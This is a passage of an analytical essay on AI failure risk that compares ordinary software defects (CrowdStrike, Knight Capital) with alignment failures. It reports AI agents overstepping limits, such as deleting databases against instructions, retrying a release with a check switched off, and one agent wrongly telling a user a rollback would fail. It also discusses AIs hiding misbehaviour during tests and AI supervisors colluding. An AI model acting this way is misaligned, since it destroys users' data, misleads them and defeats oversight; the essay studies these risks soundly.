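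If each failure costs $1,000, a defect that causes one initial failure costs $2,000 on average when the coupling *m* is 0.5 and $100,000 when *m* is 0.99.

In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) tested the model on about nine years of records from a grid with roughly 200 high-voltage lines. They found 226 cascades, which began with 296 outages and grew to 396, so each outage triggered about 0.25 others. The model predicted the distribution of cascade sizes well. But Ren and Dobson had to leave out about 260 other outages, which happened over two days, because the records didn't give their times. They also point out that 0.25 is an average over nine years, so the rate could have been much higher at times when the grid was under stress.

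Dobson and colleagues cite some evidence that grids drift towards the point where *m* is 1, because operators balance reliability against the economic benefits of using the lines heavily. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* calls this a conjecture with an unclear mechanism. The simple model also leaves out ways that a cascade can stop in real grids, such as when operators cut off some customers to relieve the strain or the grid splits into separate islands.

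### The CrowdStrike update

A single supplier can cause many components to fail at once, even if failures don't spread between them. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running its Falcon software, and millions of them crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the 21 input values the update used and the 20 the software supplied.

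CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. The file that defined this type listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. This defect did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so Falcon never read that input.

The tests missed the defect for the same reason. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position. A separate program that checked new rules was written for 21 inputs from Falcon, so it reported no error. The first few rules CrowdStrike sent to customers also used the wildcard and worked normally. Falcon had run without failing because nothing had yet triggered the defect, as with the payroll program before its first 29 February.

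On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. Falcon looked for a value that wasn't there and read past the end of its list into invalid memory. Because this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer, where an ordinary application would only have closed. Checking the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and so would testing without the wildcard. Perrow's theory describes this kind of accident, in which several small shortcomings do damage only in combination.

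CrowdStrike sends these rules out as data, without changing Falcon's code, so that it can respond quickly to new attacks. It tested new versions of the program extensively but didn't release each new rule in stages. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of Windows devices worldwide, and Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the update cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft.

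CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but this didn't help computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many of those computers crashed again before they could download a correction. Technicians often had to start computers in a recovery mode and delete the faulty update file by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of computers with Falcon online was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

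### Containing the same defect

Suppose CrowdStrike had first sent the new rules to one in every thousand of those 8.5 million computers. Each crash would have been just as disruptive, but the company could have stopped the release after about 8,500 of them. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, with a wait between stages to look for problems.

This works well for crashes because they are immediate and obvious. It would help much less with the leap-year defect, which could pass every stage in March and then fail everywhere on the same day four years later. It also wouldn't stop a defect whose failures nobody noticed during the wait.

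Another method is to have the system stop itself, as a circuit breaker does. In Gothenburg, the Swedish railways ran two separately written programs to control signals, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 used a similar design for its slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If the two programs disagreed by too much, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. A defect in one program might then delay a train instead of causing a collision. But if both programs make the same mistake, they will agree and the system won't stop.

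### Programs that fail together

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of many components at once for one shared reason. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how often this happens to programs written by different people. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss their work. After each program had passed 200 required tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

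The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the defects appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

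In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write programs. They varied the tool, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

| | Students (1986) | AI coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
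| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | 115 |

Many of the AI-written programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several companies' models.

Voting among the programs still helped, because it removed most of the mistakes that few programs made, though it left the common ones. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs out of a million, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on an average of 131. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419.

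Both experiments used the same small programming problem, so the exact figures may not apply to other software. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that most research on AI-written code tests whether the code is correct, which doesn't show whether separately generated programs fail independently.

### When different models make the same mistake

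Different language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

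Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human test-takers would also agree on many of them. More worryingly, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between them.

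Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overrating was often worse for models from the grader's own company. A developer who uses one AI to watch for another's failures therefore has less protection than if the two models' errors were independent.

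Wrong test answers aren't alignment failures, and two models could share mistakes about chemistry without sharing unintended aims. But Hanson's limit on the damage from AI requires that many separate ventures don't all go wrong together, and these results give some reason to doubt that buying models from different companies ensures this.

### A million copies of one model

Copies of a single model have far more in common than models from different companies, because they share the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Copies can still behave differently, since their instructions differ and their word choice is usually partly random. But if training has given the model an unintended disposition, every copy has it.

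Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI agent has a dangerous disposition, and a company runs a million agents. If the agents' dispositions were independent, about 10,000 agents would have it, and the actual number would almost certainly be between 9,500 and 10,500. If the agents are copies of one model, the expected number is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that none of them has it and a 1% chance that all of them do.

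For this kind of risk, a million copies of a model act more like one component than a million independent ones. A mildly misaligned disposition might cause a million small failures, which could still be benign. The danger is greater if something triggers it in every copy at about the same time, such as a date, a news event or an update to a tool they all use. Backup agents that are also copies would then fail along with the agents they are meant to replace.

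### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Developers hope to make up for imperfect alignment techniques by combining several, an approach called *defence in depth*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the techniques failing independently. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and a disaster requires all ten to fail, the risk of disaster is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and 10% when the techniques always fail together.

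Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the total risk. If a condition that defeats all ten techniques has a 1% chance of occurring, the overall risk is at least 1%, however well the techniques work otherwise. That is a hundred million times the risk if they failed independently.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

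- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has another AI do the rating, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and that the two that use AI supervisors are also vulnerable to a sixth, collusion between AIs.

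Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering detects and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai expect each technique to cover most of the other's weaknesses. But they also write that six of the seven techniques, including these two, could fail if a model applies its alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

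Dung and Mai base these judgments on the research literature and call them highly exploratory. The judgments aren't always consistent. Their table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. Techniques that share a vulnerability also won't always fail together. Still, Dung and Mai give good reasons not to multiply the techniques' failure rates as if they were independent, especially for the three that fit easily into current training.

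### One fix for every copy

However, defects in shared code are easier to repair. A company can correct a million copies of one program by changing it once, whereas 27 students who make the same mistake have to correct 27 programs. After the July crash, CrowdStrike added the missing length check and prepared a single release to bring the fix to every affected version of Falcon for Windows. When millions of people use the same program, somebody is also more likely to find a defect early, while it has affected only a few of them.

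This advantage may well outweigh the danger of common-cause failure when failures are frequent, visible and possible to undo. An AI company that discovers its model is giving rude answers can replace the model everywhere, which is much easier than retraining a million rude employees. This supports the view that most AI bugs will be fine.

Correcting a defect after it appears helps less when the first serious failure affects many copies at once. CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready long before most of the crashed computers could use it, because the crash had cut them off from the update system. Someone also has to notice the defect, which may take a long time if the copies that check for failures share it.

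CrowdStrike sent its rules out quickly to protect customers against new attacks, so nobody had time to stop the faulty one. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a bad update, but most customers then wait longer for new protection.

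## How acting without human approval changes the damage

Staged releases work because they give people a chance to step in. A system's *autonomy* is how much it may do, and for how long, before a person approves or checks its actions. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to step in, so the same defect can do far more damage.

### Five factors

If a failure repeats until somebody stops it, the loss is roughly

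*r* × *h* × (*d* + *s*) × (1 − *u*),

where *r* is the number of harmful actions per minute, *h* is the harm each one does, *d* is the number of minutes until someone notices, *s* is the number of further minutes until someone can stop it, and *u* is the share of the harm that people can undo.

Suppose a defect in a shop's refund software makes it overpay some customers. The table compares two ways of using the software, with invented numbers.

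| | A clerk approves each refund | An AI agent pays refunds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid refunds per minute | 0.5 | 20 |
| Overpayment on each | $20 | $60 |
| Minutes until someone notices | 10 | 240 |
| Further minutes until someone stops it | 2 | 10 |
| Share recovered | 75% | 50% |
| Loss | $30 | $150,000 |

The loss is 5,000 times as large, although no single factor gets more than 40 times worse. The agent works faster because it doesn't wait for a clerk. It also handles bigger refunds, since the owner saves little by automating only the small ones. Nobody reads the refunds as they go out, so nobody notices the mistake until someone checks the accounts. That person then has to work out which system is overpaying, and meanwhile some customers spend the money.

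Autonomy may also make failures more frequent. The AI company Anthropic warns in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that agents with less human oversight have more room to misread what users want.

Sometimes a single action does all the damage, as when an agent deletes a database. Speed and stopping time then hardly matter, and the loss is *h* × (1 − *u*). Watching the agent doesn't help because the harm is complete before anyone can react, so the owner has to rely on setting limits beforehand, approving the action first, or keeping a backup.

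### Mistakes that people catch

The clerk in the first shop probably also catches some overpayments. These never appear in the accounts as losses, so the software looks better than it is. If reviewers catch a share *k* of harmful outputs, removing the reviewers multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 20 times if they were catching 95% and 100 times if they were catching 99%. The better the reviewers are, the less an owner can learn from the past record about how the software would do without them.

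The same problem affects the defect records behind step 1, the claim that most software defects do little harm. When a monitoring station displays the wrong drug dose, a nurse may notice that the number looks odd. If a pump took the dose directly from the station, nobody would have the chance to catch the error.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic also gives examples, adapted from an internal log, of actions that reviewers need to catch. One user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have been somebody else's. Another agent tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with the check switched off.

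People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A tired reviewer catches fewer mistakes, so removing that reviewer adds less damage than removing an attentive one would.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its own researchers intervene in agents' work. Of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half had involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed if nobody had intervened.

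### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one computer while installing new software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled, but this defect did no harm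 for seven years because nothing switched the code on.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated it. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

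On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

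The average trade lost only about $115, but the router made about 89,000 trades a minute. A person placing an order by hand every five seconds would have made 540 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $62,000 at the same average loss per trade.

Senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, and the firm spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop it. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

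Knight's staff could have caught the mistake before trading began. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent them 97 automatic emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The table estimates what it would have been if Knight had stopped the router earlier.

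| When the router stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $460 million |
| After 10 minutes | $102 million |
| After 1 minute | $10 million |
| When the unwanted positions reach $2 million | $140,000 |

The one-minute and ten-minute figures assume losses built up evenly. They are probably too high, because fewer servers were running Power Peg at first and a smaller position is easier to sell without moving the price.

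The last row uses a limit Knight already had. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. At the average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000.

The defect is the same in every row. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

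Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems might send erroneous orders. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect milder failures to come before severe ones, as happened here, but Knight learned too little from the milder failure.

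### Replit and AWS

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's database even though Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, as The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

Lemkin was still developing the app, but the agent also had access to the production database, which held the live data. According to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin ordered a freeze on changes and discovered the loss when he returned to the project. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by LatestLY.

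The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin got the data back anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, he could have lost the data permanently.

The second case happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that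 the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although they normally would.

In a public reply, Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured an access role and that this could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

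| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Could change the live database | Those of an engineer whose access was broader than intended |
| Time to detection | Not reported; Lemkin found the loss on returning to the project | Not reported; the interruption lasted 13 hours |
| What people recovered | The data | The service; no reported loss of data |

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same disruption, but AI tools could still make such mistakes more likely. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that they do, but neither side gave error rates. The dispute matters less for explaining the size of the loss, because both accounts say the engineer's access was too broad.

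Both cases were fairly benign. The AWS interruption was far milder than an October 2025 outage that took ChatGPT and many other services offline. Some agents have since done more lasting damage.

- In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.
- In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame").
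- Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at a rate of about 28,000 a minute, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. A person deleting one file a second would have needed more than 13 hours.
- An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of editing on a TV series, which then couldn't air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

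Journalists covered these cases because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents do such things. But the cases show that people can't count on being able to roll back an agent's actions.

### Longer tasks and less approval

The research group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours.

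Recent AI models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This is a news report on METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

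METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent acts without supervision. Anthropic studied the second more directly in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In half of its stretches of work, Claude Code ran for less than about 45 seconds before it finished, it asked a question, or the user interrupted it. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in January 2026, which is at least as long as Knight's router took to lose $460 million. These stretches later became somewhat shorter.

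People also give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they are replacing advance approval with watching and stepping in. That can work well against a mistake that builds up over time, but it wouldn't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

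Some people now have more agents than they can watch. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Even if the researchers had done nothing but supervise, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention. Few other organisations are likely to use agents this heavily yet.

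### Holding losses down

Greater autonomy doesn't have to mean greater losses, because the owner can reduce the other factors. Suppose the shop keeps its agent and still makes 20 overpayments a minute. It limits refunds so that each overpayment is at most $20, installs an alarm that stops the agent within five minutes, and delays payments for a day so that it can cancel 95% of them. The loss is then

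20 × $20 × 5 × 0.05 = $100.

This is only about three times what the shop lost with the clerk, although the agent overpays 40 times as often.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to build in such protections. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. They also count on slow adoption in risky sectors and on regulators responding to new dangers. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which pause the market when prices move too far.

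Knight's case partly supports them. The loss fell mainly on Knight, as Hanson would expect, though its trades also moved the prices that other investors paid. But the SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight had been violating it for over a year by the time of the loss. The SEC's first action under the rule was against Knight. Even in a closely regulated industry, the rule didn't ensure that every firm had adequate controls.

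Requiring human approval only for an AI agent's irreversible actions looks promising. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (individual actions such as running a command or sending a message), and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need approval about four times, few enough for a person to consider each request carefully.

Those four actions are hard to recognise in advance. The agent that mistook a live database for a test one would probably not have asked for permission, because it would have judged the deletion harmless. Limits enforced outside the agent avoid this problem. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so an agent working on one can't delete the other.

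In Anthropic's data, about 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Cursor reports that many of its agents' commands are already covered by lists of permitted commands or by sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer.

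These figures are encouraging, but about 200,000 of the calls had no visible safeguard. Some of those may have had protections that Anthropic couldn't see, since it used Claude to classify each call from limited context. More seriously, the figures don't show whether safeguards covered the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions, where they matter most. Human involvement was also less common on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%).

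The data cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work. The share of irreversible actions may rise as agents spread to fields where mistakes are harder to undo.

Companies also tend to add safeguards only after something has gone wrong. That was when Replit separated its databases, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, and CrowdStrike introduced staged releases. This approach works if the first failure is small enough to recover from. Knight recovered from a $7.5 million mistake, but its next one nearly bankrupted it.

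## Where alignment failures differ from ordinary defects

Coupling and autonomy can make any defect more damaging, including one in an AI system. If nothing else set alignment failures apart, a forecaster could start from software defect data and adjust for where people use the system. But ordinary defects have four properties that alignment failures may lack. The leap-year mistake in the payroll program has all of them:

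- It doesn't seek out harm. The program fails on 29 February because of the calendar, however much or little a failure on that day would cost.
- It doesn't hide. The program makes the same mistake whether or not an auditor is watching.
- It stays local. A mistake about leap years doesn't make the company's email program insult customers.
- People can find it and fix it. A programmer can point to the faulty line, correct it and run the program again to check.

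According to step 3 of the argument, alignment failures have the same distribution of severity as software defects. This is plausible only if alignment failures share these properties, or if the properties they lack don't affect severity.

### Mistakes in what a system aims for

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander imagines an AI trained to bake cakes that ends up aiming for a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this aim 94%, but a strange crystal that no human would want satisfies it 99.9%. The mistake hardly matters while the AI can only bake, but once it can make the crystals, it has a reason to stop making cake.

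In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) counts a system as having a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. An AI can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. For example, we can predict some of a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to capture the queen.

A faulty aim can make rare outcomes common. Suppose one in every 1,000 things a system could do would be disastrous. A system that picks at random will rarely choose one of them. But if the disastrous options serve the system's aim best, and it compares several options and takes the one that best serves that aim, it will choose a disastrous option whenever the comparison includes one.

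| Options the system compares | Chance that it chooses a disastrous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The share of disastrous options is the same in every row, so the added danger comes only from the better search. This is a worst case, because many faulty aims don't favour disasters. For example, the boat-racing agent's faulty aim only wasted a race.

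A coding mistake once produced something close to the worst case. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes early experiments in training a language model on people's ratings of its text. In one, the researchers wanted the model to continue a passage in a positive tone. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured text that people would rate lowest.

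The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually produce gibberish on its own. It also reversed the sign of a penalty for departing from natural language, so the model still wrote fluently but was trained to get low ratings. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

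This failure was fairly benign because it happened in an experiment, and the researchers noticed it and could correct the code and train again. They also suggested letting any rater stop the training, much as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. Still, the reversed sign trained the model to consistently produce what people had said they least wanted, whereas a typical bug would have degraded its output at random.

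The distinction between mistakes and aims also supports a more optimistic argument. Humanity is hard to wipe out by accident, so random mistakes will hardly ever cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Only systems that are in effect trying to cause one would then matter. Such a system would have to cope well with unfamiliar situations, since it would have no past catastrophe to learn from. But a system that can do this should also understand unusual instructions, which makes it less likely to misread what people want.

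The first half of this argument seems right for extinction, but not for severe harm in general. Knight Capital's router nearly bankrupted the firm, though it wasn't designed to cause harm. The second half is weaker, because greater skill would fix an AI's misunderstandings of what people want, but the AI could still pursue a faulty goal.

Anyone who accepts the first half must also give up step 3 for the worst failures. If only systems with harmful aims can cause an existential catastrophe, millions of harmless coding mistakes are no evidence about how likely such a catastrophe is, because those mistakes had no aims.

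### Defects that attackers look for

Security vulnerabilities, the defects that attackers can use, fall between ordinary bugs and faulty aims because the harmful aim belongs to the attacker rather than the software.

Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relied on. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. If someone sent a single word and claimed it was 64,000 characters long, the other computer returned the word along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. Like CrowdStrike's Falcon, OpenSSL read past the end of its data. Ordinary programs state the true length, so normal use didn't reveal the defect, and it went unnoticed for about two years.

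Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used library for recording what a program does. If the recorded text contained a specially written address, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it. An attacker might only have to type the address into a login form. The flaw was present for more than seven years before its disclosure in December 2021. Customers using the affected programs were unlikely ever to type such an address by chance.

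Attackers used Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated it. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* reported that in July 2022 the board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j. But the response took a lot of work even without such attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on it, which is about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board told organisations to prepare to deal with Log4j vulnerabilities for years.

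Most vulnerabilities never cause a recorded attack. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) compares the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities with the main public catalogue. In December 2024 the list had 1,228 entries and the catalogue about 260,000, so the list covered 0.5% of the catalogue. The list includes only products that matter to the government or critical infrastructure, and the paper also cites a study in which attackers had exploited 5% of vulnerabilities.

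More recently, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found that attackers exploited less than 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025, according to CIO Dive. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those six months. This ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. All these shares may be too low, because some attacks go unnoticed and others come years after a vulnerability is published.

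So even with people searching for harmful defects, something like step 4 holds, and most vulnerabilities are harmless in practice. But attackers don't choose at random, so they can do a lot of damage even if 99% of vulnerabilities are nearly harmless. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which 990 allow $100 of damage each and ten allow $1 million each. Somebody who stumbled on one by chance would do about $10,100 of damage on average, while an attacker who looked for the most valuable one would do $1 million.

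Attackers may exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities partly because they have limited time. Garrity found that the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in half a year, while the number exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI tools helped to discover, though many of the 1,061 are too recent to judge.

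A misaligned AI would be both the defect and the attacker. No outsider would need to notice what the defect made possible, and the limits on human attackers' time might not apply. How much worse this would be than an ordinary defect depends on how capable the AI is and what people let it do.

### Failures that stay hidden

People can still correct a faulty aim if they see it early. But Alexander's cake-making AI might know that its developers would retrain it or turn it off if it started making crystals, so it might keep baking until they couldn't stop it. Alexander compares it to an American whose real loyalty is to the Soviet Union. A clever one would spend years acting as a model patriot, join the CIA and wait for a chance to pass on secrets.

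Few people manage this, because most are bad liars, grow attached to their friends and care about other things more than politics. Alexander worries that an AI might be better at it. If it is, developers who fix failures as they appear would catch the bugs that make an AI too stupid to hide its failures, but miss the ones that make it hide them well.

Suppose developers' models start with 1,000 unintended dispositions. Of these, 990 show openly, and ten are hidden because they include a tendency to behave well during tests. Each round of testing finds and removes 95% of the open ones but only 5% of the hidden ones.

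| Rounds of testing | Open ones left | Hidden ones left | Hidden share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 99% |

After three rounds, the developers have found about 991 dispositions, more than 99.8% of which were open and easy to catch. Someone who inferred from this record that the remaining dispositions are also open and easy to catch would be wrong about almost all of them.

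Tests miss ordinary defects too. CrowdStrike's tests missed one in Falcon, but a single different test would have exposed it because Falcon didn't behave differently when tested. More varied tests help much less against a system that can recognise a test and behave well in it.

To hide in this way, an AI has to know that it is an AI and that its developers can change it. Researchers call this knowledge *situational awareness*. Dung expects very capable systems to develop it because it helps them do well in training. For example, a model that knows what its raters mistakenly believe can earn higher ratings by agreeing with them. If a system has this awareness, developers who punish the misbehaviour they detect may teach it to hide its misbehaviour better.

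This argument about what training would favour depends on the AI pursuing one aim consistently over a long time. Alexander considers such consistency one of the main points on which optimists and pessimists differ. The more an AI resembles a loose collection of habits, the less likely it is to keep up a long deception. Alexander expects consistency to increase gradually, which would give people time to work with capable AIs that can't yet plot against them.

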